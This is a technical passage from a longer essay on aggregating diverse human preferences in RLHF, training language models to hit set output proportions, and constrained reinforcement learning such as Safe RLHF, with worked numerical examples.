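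An ensemble can fit votes that a single reward function cannot, such as the earlier cycle in which 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each column below is an ensemble that reproduces the three vote shares exactly.

| Ranking, best first | Weight in ensemble 1 | Weight in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 40% |
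| C, B, A | 20% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 20% |

The two ensembles differ in how many people like each answer best. A is the favourite of 40% in the first and 20% in the second, and for B the figures are reversed. A developer can't tell from pairwise shares which ensemble is right, however many votes they collect. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated ensemble instead of the true one. To learn how many people favour each answer, a developer would have to ask about more than two answers at once.

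They prove that a good ensemble can be small. If we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair that a share p of annotators decide one way is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble must do at least as well as this average, so 25 reward functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for 5 points. The proof doesn't show how to find the ensemble, since nobody can observe an annotator's full reward function. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

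A calibrated ensemble could still contain a reward function that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues therefore bound the weight of outliers. The developer picks a number m of at least 2. If the typical calibration error is e, a reward function is an outlier when its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds (m + 1)e plus m times the lowest achievable rate. Outliers hold at most 1/(m − 1) of the weight, and removing them raises the typical error to at most e + 1/(m − 1).

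Suppose the best single reward function disagrees with annotators 2% of the time, e is 1 point and m is 11. Then reward functions that disagree more than 34% of the time hold at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 11 points. The bound is much weaker when annotators often disagree with each other. In the four datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, even a reward function that always matched the majority would disagree with 16% to 37% of votes. With m at 11, the threshold would be above 100%, so no reward function could count as an outlier.

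| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes per comparison | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from reward models instead of people | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

For each dataset, they trained eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, fitting each new model to the error left by the earlier ones. They compared the ensembles with the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve by picking a winner for each pair. Ensembles of only two to four models beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

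The benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. When a majority share p of people favour one answer, a reward function that picks that answer has a squared error of (1 − p)². An ensemble of two opposite reward functions always predicts 50%, so its error is (p − 0.5)². The difference between the two errors is 0.75 − p, so this uninformative pair has the lower error whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results on Reddit TL;DR are stronger evidence because the uninformative pair would do clearly worse on that dataset. Comparing against a single Bradley-Terry model's predicted probabilities would also have been a harder test, since such a model can predict a 60% share without an ensemble.

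### What votes leave out

Even perfect calibration reproduces only who prefers what, not how much they care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
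| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If everyone votes for the option they prefer, medium beats both short and long by two to one, although it has the lowest average utility. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, medium still wins each contest, with 50.3% of the votes. If medium's utility rises from 1 to 3 for the first two groups, nobody's ranking changes, but medium's average rises to 2.33 and it becomes the best option.

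Noisy votes contain some information about how strongly people prefer an option, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Shirali and colleagues prove that this information isn't enough to rank options by average utility when the votes are anonymous. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility can be lost as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers.

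Pairwise votes can tie even when one answer has a higher average utility than the others. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the odds that someone picks the better of two options are exp(5 × the utility gap). One tenth of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The rest get 0 from A and 0.044 from each of the others. Every pair of answers then splits the votes 50/50, yet A's average utility is 0.10 and the others' is 0.04. If each user compares only one pair, no method can identify A from the votes.

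With choices this consistent, any method that sees one comparison per user has a worst-case distortion of at least 2.5. This minimum grows roughly in proportion to the value set to 5 in the formula. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. The method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

RLHF can do much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, labellers mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, that the base model almost never produces. The reward model fits the comparisons with C at the expense of the rare ones between A and B, and ranks A and B in the wrong order. A limit on KL divergence then forces the trained model to choose between A and B. The example needs a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers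 the model gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens without one. Researchers still dispute how serious the problem is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

A little information about who voted helps. Shirali and colleagues show that collecting two comparisons from each person allows a partial correction, because together they reveal how widely people's preferences vary. If every type of user votes on every pair of options, a developer can find the best policy directly, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type.

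### Percentages instead of choices

Another remedy is to ask labellers for more than a single choice. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let each labeller divide 100% among the candidate answers by how much they like each one. They argue that this can express preferences more accurately than picking one answer, and that it removes the need to assume how rewards produce choices.

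The percentages still need an interpretation before anyone can combine them. Gölz and colleagues recall an older result that vote totals reveal total utilities if each person's utilities add up to 1 and each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility. People could instead report percentages that follow the exponential formula behind Bradley-Terry, and the readers of summaries would then give quite different answers.

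| Group | Short, medium, long if proportional to utility | Short, medium, long if exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0%, 20%, 80% | 2%, 5%, 94% |
| Likes short summaries | 80%, 20%, 0% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0%, 100%, 0% | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| Average | 27%, 47%, 27% | 39%, 22%, 39% |

On the first reading, medium wins, because someone with a slight preference has as many percentage points to assign as someone with a strong one. On the second, short and long win, as they do on average utility. A developer who asks for percentages should therefore tell people what 80% means, for example "I would want this answer in 80% of cases".

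### One person, an average or a disagreement

A reward function fitted to averages can describe one person's values, the average of many people's values, or how those people disagree. The numbers look alike in each case, so the developer has to decide which interpretation the data and the task support.

Reading the inferred reward function as one person's values makes sense when one person produced the data, or when the question has a right answer and the variation is mostly error. If nine in ten annotators mark a sum as correct, the tenth probably made a mistake. When people in a group have different tastes, the same reading produces what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", like the commuter who values a minute at 99 cents.

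Averaging is useful because a company often ships one model to everyone and has to compromise between their preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of people's rewards give an answer that the preference data can determine. For example, adding ten points to all of one person's scores wouldn't change their comparisons or the ranking by average, but it might change who is worst off, so a rule that maximises the lowest score could pick a different answer.

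That argument assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit comes from how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time appears to have a reward gap of 3, and someone who picks it 73% of the time appears to have a gap of 1. If the second person cares as much but clicks carelessly, the average gives them a third as much influence.

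Describing the disagreement avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate model on each reward function in an ensemble, then showing the user several answers, letting the user choose a model, or sampling a model according to its weight. These approaches suit stories and matters of taste. On highly contested topics, they warn, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than one that reflects the population's views. An ensemble's weights differ from credences over moral views, although both assign percentages to reward functions. A weight of 20% means that the reward function represents a fifth of the votes, not that it has a one-in-five chance of being right.

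Developers need to choose between these readings before they collect data. To estimate an average, they need to know which votes came from the same person and, ideally, how strongly that person felt. To describe disagreement, they need several votes on each comparison, which many datasets lack. Most comparisons in the original Reddit TL;DR dataset had only one labeller, so Halpern and colleagues had to discard them.

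## Training language models to produce set proportions

If a developer wants half of a model's biographies to be about women, the exponential tilt defines the ideal probability of each finished biography. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the tilt gives no practical way to choose the next token. The developer still has to train a network to write biographies with the tilted probabilities.

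### Generation with distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies, and they called the method generation with distributional control. Classifiers supply the features. For the biographies these were crude: one compared the numbers of female and male pronouns, and others looked for words associated with a profession. Only 7.4% of the model's biographies were of women, so a 50% target means multiplying the odds of a woman by 12.5. Once the multipliers are known, training repeats four steps:

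1. Draw biographies from a proposal model, which at first is the base model.
2. Give each biography a weight, equal to its base probability times exp(λφ), divided by the proposal model's probability of writing it.
3. Adjust the model in training to make each biography more likely, in proportion to its weight.
4. If the model in training is now closer to the tilted distribution than the proposal model is, make it the new proposal model.

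In the first round the base probability cancels, so a biography of a woman has a weight of 12.5 and one of a man has a weight of 1. In a batch of 1,000 with 74 women, the women's weights total 925 and the men's 926, so the model learns as if the batch were evenly split. Once 30% of the proposal model's biographies are about women, a woman's biography gets only 2.3 times the weight of a man's. More even weights make training less noisy, which helps most when the base model rarely produces the feature.

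| Experiment | Feature | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four proportions at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Scientists only, half of them women | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

Every rate moved in the right direction, but those that had to rise ended 8 to 25 points below their targets. Either the multipliers or the network's training could have caused the shortfall. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) provide evidence in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* that the training was responsible. They filtered the output of the scientist model, whose texts were 69.0% about scientists and 27.3% about women by their measurements. Their program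 keeps each text with a probability proportional to its weight, capped at one. A stricter setting discards more texts and brings the rest closer to the tilted distribution.

When the program kept one text in ten, 99.7% of the texts it kept were about scientists and 44.8% were about women. When it kept one in a thousand, the figures were 99.8% and 49.5%. So the tilted distribution did have the right proportions, and a developer could get close to them by generating ten drafts per biography. However, the proportions are only as accurate as the features used to measure them. For example, one of the four samples that Eikema and colleagues print from the one-in-a-thousand setting describes a "writer, translator, and philosopher specializing in the history of show business".

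### Reward maximisation and distribution matching

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 to compare distribution matching with reward maximisation, which is how most developers train language models. In six of the ten tasks, every text had to have some property, such as containing the word "WikiLeaks" or expressing a positive sentiment. Training on the reward alone achieved this quickly, but the texts became repetitive. Adding a KL penalty reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it, and training was unstable. Models trained by distribution matching stayed closer to the original GPT-2 and produced more varied texts.

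In an earlier experiment, Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a language model for very positive texts, with a KL penalty, and its outputs became repetitive. The same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times in 10,000 sampled outputs.

The other four tasks involved proportions, such as mentioning a woman in half of all texts. Korbak and colleagues left the reward maximisers out of these, arguing that a reward for single texts can't express a proportion. That is true of a fixed reward of 1 for each text that mentions a woman, but with a KL penalty, the tilted distribution is the optimum for a reward of βλ for each such text. The experiments don't test whether a reward maximiser with that reward would reach 50% in practice, which is the comparison most relevant to aggregate constraints.

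Korbak and colleagues did make distribution matching more efficient by borrowing a technique from reinforcement learning. In the original method every weight is positive, so training makes every sampled text more likely and relies on the differences in size. They subtracted a constant, called a baseline. When the samples come from the model in training, the weight becomes proportional to

target probability / model's probability − 1

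which is positive for texts that the model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. In a task that required the word "amazing", with batches of 256 texts, the improved method reached a 50% success rate after a million samples, and the original method never reached it.

### Rewarding under-represented categories

MaD-RL, which Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta published in September 2026, applies the same idea to categories of answers. It counts the answers in each category, so it doesn't need the probability of each text. The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Since GRPO already produces answers in groups, a program can sort each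 group into categories and compare each category's share with a target.

Let t be the target share of a category and q the model's share. One measure of the total error is

D = ½ × the sum over categories of (q − t)²

If a category's share rises by a small amount, D changes by (q − t) times that amount. To reduce D, training should therefore push each share upwards with a force of t − q, where a negative force pushes it down. In this kind of reinforcement learning, giving every answer in a category a reward of R pushes the category's share upwards with a force of R. So the right reward for each answer is

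target share − observed share

for the category it belongs to. Other measures of error lead to other rewards by the same route: find how D changes with each share, and reverse the sign.

| Measure of error | Reward for an answer in the category |
|---|---|
| Squared error | t − q |
| Forward KL (target from model) | t/q − 1 |
| Reverse KL (model from target) | ln(t/q) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ ln(m/q), where m = (t + q)/2 |

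Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the target and from the model to their midpoint m. The forward KL reward is Korbak and colleagues' signed weight, with category shares in place of text probabilities.

Suppose a developer wants solutions in English, Spanish, French and Hindi in equal shares. The model solves one problem eight times, writing five solutions in English, two in Spanish, one in French and none in Hindi.

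| Language | Observed share | Squared error | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.5% | −0.375 | −0.60 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| Spanish | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 12.5% | +0.125 | +1.00 | +0.69 | +0.20 |
| Hindi | 0% | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Under squared error the average is −0.22, so the Spanish solutions score above average and become more likely, even though Spanish already has its target share. The French solution's final score is 1.7 under squared error and 2.3 under forward KL, which is more sensitive to rare categories.

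The solutions should also be correct, so Kulkarni and colleagues usually added the rewards for the two goals, with a weight of 0.55 to 0.9 on correctness and the rest on the mix. With a weight of 0.7 and squared error, a correct English solution in the example scores 0.59, a correct French one 0.74 and a wrong French one 0.04. They also tried adjusting only the rewards of correct answers, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for being in a rare language. Neither method was consistently better.

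### Results on mathematics and code

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. It solved mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target was 20% for each language. The other, the peaked target, was 0% for two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and one third for each of the other three.

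By default, the model wrote almost all its solutions in English and Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained it briefly on correct solutions in all five languages, until it used them nearly equally often. Then they ran 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per problem. For the final test, the model answered 200 new problems four times each, with prompts that didn't mention a language.

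Training on correctness alone pulled the mathematics solutions towards Chinese or Spanish and the programs back towards Python. Every run with the even target ended closer to an even mix than the best correctness-only run. On mathematics, the median Jensen-Shannon divergence was below 0.008 nats for all four rewards, meaning that each language's share typically missed its target by at most five percentage points.

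The peaked target separated the rewards more clearly.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with a target mix | Divergence from peaked target, reverse KL | Divergence from peaked target, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.006 | 0.095 |

If the permitted languages had equal shares, a divergence of 0.006 would mean that about 2% of programs were in Python or C++, and 0.095 would mean about 25%. Squared error fit the peaked target worst on all three tests. The ranking of the other rewards is less certain. Reverse KL fit best in five of the six combinations of test and target, but forward KL fit best in a simpler task without a correctness reward. Changing the weight on correctness also affected the fit about as much as changing the reward did.

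Controlling the mix lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with training on correctness alone, depending on the test and the reward. Some loss was likely because the model is better in some languages than in others. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 46.5% of its C++ attempts and 15.1% of its Go attempts. Moving ten points of share from C++ to Go would therefore lower accuracy by about three points, even if the model's skill in each language stayed the same. Its skill did change, with success in Go rising to between 16.5% and 21.0%, depending on the reward and target. These figures don't fully separate changes in skill from changes in the mix, since the model could choose Go mainly for easier problems. The peaked target also lowered accuracy because it banned the two languages in which the model programs best.

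In the simpler task, the model had to name one of five things, such as an ocean, and spread its answers evenly over all five. When the prompt didn't list the options, the model also had to identify them itself, and at least 9.8% of its answers fell outside the five, compared with at most 4% when the prompt listed them.

### Categories that disappear

The Hindi row of the example shows a weakness of learning from samples. Hindi is furthest below its target, but the group contains no Hindi solution to reward. In some runs, Kulkarni and colleagues saw a category with a positive target fall below 2% of answers. At 2%, a category is missing from 72% of groups of 16, and at 0.1% it is missing from 98%. If every answer in a group belongs to the same category, they all get the same reward for the mix. Subtracting the group's average leaves zero, so this reward does not help restore the lost category.

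Even when a rare answer does appear, counting overestimates its share. Suppose the target is 20% and the true share is 0.1%. The forward KL reward should be 0.2/0.001 − 1 = 199, but one answer in a group of 16 has an observed share of 6.25%, so its reward is only 2.2. This is why the experiments needed the initial training in all five languages. Without it, the model would have produced almost nothing except English and Python, leaving few answers in the other languages to reward.

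Generation with distributional control has some protection against this problem because it samples from the proposal model. If the model in training stops writing about women, it moves further from the target and can't replace the current proposal model, which keeps producing biographies of women for the batches. Neither method can recover a category that its source of samples never produces.

### Games between a model and a target

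GAPO, which Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a close predecessor of MaD-RL. As Kulkarni and colleagues describe it, GAPO also counts categories within a group, and with K valid categories, the reward for each is 1/K minus its observed share. That is the squared-error reward for an even mix, so GAPO can spread answers out but can't aim for a 70/30 split. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses similar counts for the genre, style and tone of stories, together with a reward for quality, and also encourages variety without setting a proportion.

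*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) gives a more general theory, which treats training as a game between two players. One player chooses a target distribution over answers, based on what the language model currently produces and on the developer's goal. The other player, the model, then moves towards its base distribution multiplied by the target probability of each answer. This is an exponential tilt with the logarithm of the target probability as the reward. The players alternate until neither can improve.

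Changing the goal changes only how the second player chooses the target. If the goal is variety, each answer's reward is minus the logarithm of its observed share. If the goal is a specified mix, the reward is ln t − ln q, which is MaD-RL's reverse KL reward. The theory also covers limits on averages, such as a maximum rate of harmful outputs, for which the second player adjusts a multiplier. In their experiments, Mohri and colleagues tested another goal, consistency, by rewarding answers that agreed with the model's other answers to the same question and to a paraphrase of it. This raised the accuracy of three small models on GSM8K by 3 to 9 points. Rewarding agreement pushes a model towards a single answer, so these results are not evidence that the game can hold a model at a chosen mix.

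*Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Zhong, 2026), a follow-up paper, examines the errors that come from estimating shares from small groups. The logarithm of an observed share is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true share, and the gap is largest for rare answers. With groups of 16, by the paper's approximation, the gap is 0.03 for an answer with a 50% share and 0.28 for one with a 10% share. Rare answers therefore get less reward than they should when the reward is the logarithm of an estimated target share. The paper proves that rewards built from powers of the share, without logarithms, can be estimated without this bias. The squared-error reward is one of these, but it fitted the peaked target worst in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, so the bias may matter less in practice than how strongly a reward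 corrects for rare categories.

### Choosing the category before writing

Another approach makes the model choose a category before it writes. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, studied how a model responds to many requests of the same kind. The requests concerned 39 occupations in Britain and the United States, and the attributes were gender, race and sentiment. For gender, the target was either an even split or the occupation's actual split in official statistics.

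One method assigns a steering token to each category, for example one for men and one for women. During training, a KL term makes the probabilities of the tokens match the target proportions, and a second term teaches the model to write text that fits the token before it. To answer a request, the model draws a token at random from these probabilities and continues from it. The KL term uses the model's probability for every steering token, including those it would almost never draw, so a rare category still receives a correction.

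The table gives the average error in percentage points for one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, with even targets. The gender columns cover British occupations. In the short task the model only had to name an attribute, and in the long one it wrote a story about a day in a worker's life.

| Method | Gender, short answer | Gender, story | Sentiment, short answer | Sentiment, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
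| No training | 31 | 34 | 41 | 42 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 33 | 36 | 44 | 33 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the target mix | 8 | 34 | 16 | 42 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 50 | 31 | 36 | 42 |
| Steering tokens | 5 | 34 | 11 | 32 |

Stating the target in the prompt helped little, perhaps because the model writes each answer without seeing the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples that already had the right mix did much better, and steering tokens did better still. The improvement extended to occupations outside the training data. After training on British occupations only, the same model had an error of 5 points with steering tokens on American occupations with even targets, compared with 19 points with ordinary fine-tuning. With both Llama models, however, steering tokens did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on this test.

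DPO, which trains directly on pairwise labels, had an error of 50 points on gender, meaning that every answer for a given occupation named the same gender. This happened with all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested. They attribute it to DPO's tendency to converge on a single best answer. That explanation seems incomplete, because their training pairs preferred men and women equally often, and with such pairs the DPO optimum keeps the model's starting mix of genders. Something else in the training runs probably caused the collapse, so it is weak evidence against pairwise labels in general.

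In stories, the steering token's probability can be exactly right even when the text that follows doesn't match the token. For gender, the error was as large as with no training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in longer texts. Sentiment was easier to control, and steering tokens had the lowest sentiment error in stories for all four models.

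### Counting within a prompt or across prompts

A target of 50% women among characters can apply to each prompt separately or to all prompts together. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests for stories about nurses and about engineers. If every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man, the model meets a pooled constraint of 50% but violates a per-prompt constraint for both prompts. A model that meets the per-prompt constraint also meets the pooled one.

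MaD-RL can count answers per prompt or pool them across the batch. With 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, per-prompt counting compares each group of 16 with the target, and pooled counting compares all 1,024 answers with it. Kulkarni and colleagues give formulas for both but trained only with per-prompt counts. Pooling makes the observed share less noisy. If the true share is 50%, the standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points in a group of 16 and 1.6 points in the whole batch.

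Per-prompt counting also fails for small targets. Suppose a developer wants exactly 2% refusals and the model currently refuses 1% of the time. In a group of 16 answers, one refusal is a rate of 6.25%, which is above the target, so the refusal gets a negative reward. A group with no refusals gives no signal because there is nothing to compare. Training therefore makes refusals less likely, even though the model already refuses too rarely. With pooled counts, the program would find about 10 refusals among the 1,024 answers, a rate below 2%, and reward each one. A target smaller than one answer per group therefore requires pooled counts or much larger groups, unless the target is only a ceiling.

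Scores can also be pooled across prompts when training wasn't. Kulkarni and colleagues trained per prompt, but in mathematics and code they measured the mix over all 800 answers from a run. A model that always solved one problem in Hindi and the next in French could therefore get a perfect score, although per-prompt training discourages this. Their task of naming one of five things gives better evidence of control within a prompt, because they compared the shares among 32 answers to each prompt. On new topics with an even target, forward KL training had an average divergence of 0.047. Sampling noise would have given even a perfect model 0.017, so the typical miss was roughly ten percentage points per option.

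### Who chose the targets

The researchers chose the targets in all of these experiments. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of the biographies to be of women, and Kulkarni and colleagues designed the peaked target as a difficult test. Nobody giving feedback proposed a number or said whether they liked the resulting mix. The experiments therefore test whether training can reach a stated proportion, but not whether people would state proportions that they are still happy with after seeing the results.

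Jiang and colleagues' two kinds of target can be far apart. For software developers in the United States, one target is 21% women, which is their actual share of these jobs, and the other is 50%. An untrained model chose a woman 8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues argue that real-world figures suit applications that need accurate statistics, but that copying them can reinforce existing inequalities. They leave the choice of target to whoever builds the application.

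## Constrained reinforcement learning: reward under a limit on average cost

Every target in the last section described a mix the model had to match. With a limit on harm, the developer instead wants the most helpful model that stays within the limit, and is happy for harm to fall well below it.

Researchers state this kind of problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, trace the idea back to 1970, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, a system observes a state and takes an action, which brings a reward and a cost and leads to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The task is to find the policy that solves

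maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b

where b is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and the totals usually count later steps slightly less. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is the simplest case. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is only one step. The limit is then an aggregate constraint with the cost as its feature.

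### A price on cost

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes each day. Route A allows ten deliveries but draws eight complaints from pedestrians, while route B allows four deliveries and draws two complaints. The city permits at most five complaints a day on average. If the robot takes each route half the time, it averages seven deliveries and exactly five complaints a day.

The Lagrangian method finds this answer by penalising complaints. It trains the policy to maximise reward − λ × cost, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost.

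| Policy | Deliveries | Complaints | Net reward at λ = 0.5 | Net reward at λ = 1 | Net reward at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Always B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Half and half | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

With a penalty of 1 per complaint, a plain reward maximiser is indifferent between the two routes. Seven deliveries is the best possible average because no policy has a net reward above 2 at this penalty, so a policy with at most five complaints can make at most 2 + 5 = 7 deliveries.

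Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training repeats two steps:

1. Change the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α × (average cost − b)), where α is a small step size.

The penalty weight on cost rises while the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the most rewarding policy already meets the limit, the weight falls to zero.

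Most guarantees for this method assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly feasible, meaning that it stays below the limit rather than exactly at it. This condition keeps the Lagrange multiplier, the reward deducted per complaint, from growing without bound. Route B is three complaints below the limit, so a theorem from Cotter and colleagues implies that the average multiplier is at most about the range of rewards divided by that margin, or 6/3 = 2. If the city allowed only two complaints, route B would exactly meet the limit. No finite multiplier would then be enough for a robot trained with a KL penalty, because an exponential tilt never reduces the probability of route A to zero.

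### When a constraint reduces to a reward

A fixed penalty per complaint turns the constraint into part of an ordinary reward. This is enough if, at some penalty, a single policy is best and meets the cost limit. Suppose there is also a route C, with eight deliveries and five complaints. Route C has the highest net reward at any penalty between 0.67 and 1.33 per complaint, so a plain reward maximiser takes it every day and meets the limit.

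With only routes A and B, no penalty is enough to produce the best policy. If the penalty is just below 1, the robot always takes route A and breaks the limit. If it is just above 1, the robot always takes route B and gives up three deliveries a day. At exactly 1, every mix of the two is equally good, so maximising the reward doesn't require the robot to split its days evenly. The best policy has to randomise between the routes in proportions set by the limit.

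Ruling out randomisation can make the problem harder. If route C allowed only six deliveries with its five complaints, it would still be the best single route within the limit. But whatever the penalty per complaint, A or B would have a higher net reward than C, so adjusting the penalty would never lead the robot to choose C.

The KL penalty removes much of this difficulty for language models. With it, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the reward and c the cost, so the mix changes gradually with the multiplier λ. If the robot's base policy splits its days evenly, λ = 1 preserves the split. But when β is small, λ has to be set very precisely. At β = 0.1, λ = 0.95 makes the robot take route A on 95% of days, with an average of 7.7 complaints.

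### Oscillation and mixtures of models

Training that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier can fail to settle on a policy. Suppose the robot trains without a KL penalty, the multiplier starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The robot takes route A, which exceeds the limit by three complaints, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 at each step. At 1.2 the robot switches to route B, the multiplier falls to 0.9, and the robot switches back and keeps alternating. The average over many steps approaches the right mix of routes, but a developer who stops training gets a robot that always takes the same route.

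Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that this matters for chatbots because developers deploy the last model, not an average of all the models from training. They illustrate the problem with a game. In its simplest form, one player adjusts x to raise the product xy while the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size 0.1, they circle the solution and move about 0.5% further from it at each step. After 100 steps, they are 64% further away than at the start.

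Cotter and colleagues show that with neural networks, there may be no single model and set of Lagrange multipliers (the penalty weights on the constraints) at which training would settle. They therefore keep all the models from training and pick one at random for each decision. They prove that this randomised classifier comes close to meeting the constraints and to the best possible performance, provided that each round of training finds nearly the best model for the current multipliers.

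Keeping a thousand models is impractical, but Cotter and colleagues prove that m constraints never require a mixture of more than m + 1 models. With one constraint, if we plot each model as a point, with cost on one axis and reward on the other, the possible mixtures fill the shape formed by stretching a rubber band around the points. The best mixture within the limit lies on an edge of that shape, and each edge joins two points, so two models are enough. With ten regional limits, eleven models are enough, and a standard linear program finds the proportions.

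A randomised classifier can give two identical loan applicants different decisions. This may be unacceptable, so Cotter and colleagues also tested methods that produce a single model, though without the same guarantees. Randomness is less of a problem for language models, which usually sample their answers anyway.

Limits on rates need one more adjustment because a classifier's positive rate jumps as individual decisions flip, leaving no useful gradient for training. Cotter and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the rate to update the model, but use the actual rate to update the weight of the penalty for breaking the limit. The weight therefore responds to the quantity that the person limited.

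*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained training as preparation for the worst case, in which an opponent sets the penalty weight λ after seeing the policy. Suppose the robot's score is reward − λ × (cost − 5), and the opponent can choose any λ from 0 to 2. Always taking route A or always taking route B scores 4 in the worst case, while splitting evenly between them scores 7 whatever the weight. The worst-case problem is equivalent to constrained training only if some policy keeps average cost strictly below the limit and the opponent's range includes the right weight. If the opponent could choose a weight of at most 0.5, route A would score at least 8.5, and the robot would choose it and break the limit.

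### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrangian method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can be rated more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave only one overall preference.

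The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons and safety labels train a cost model. Each safety label counts as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 therefore corresponds to an 88% chance that a crowdworker would label the answer harmful, and a cost of −3 to a 5% chance.

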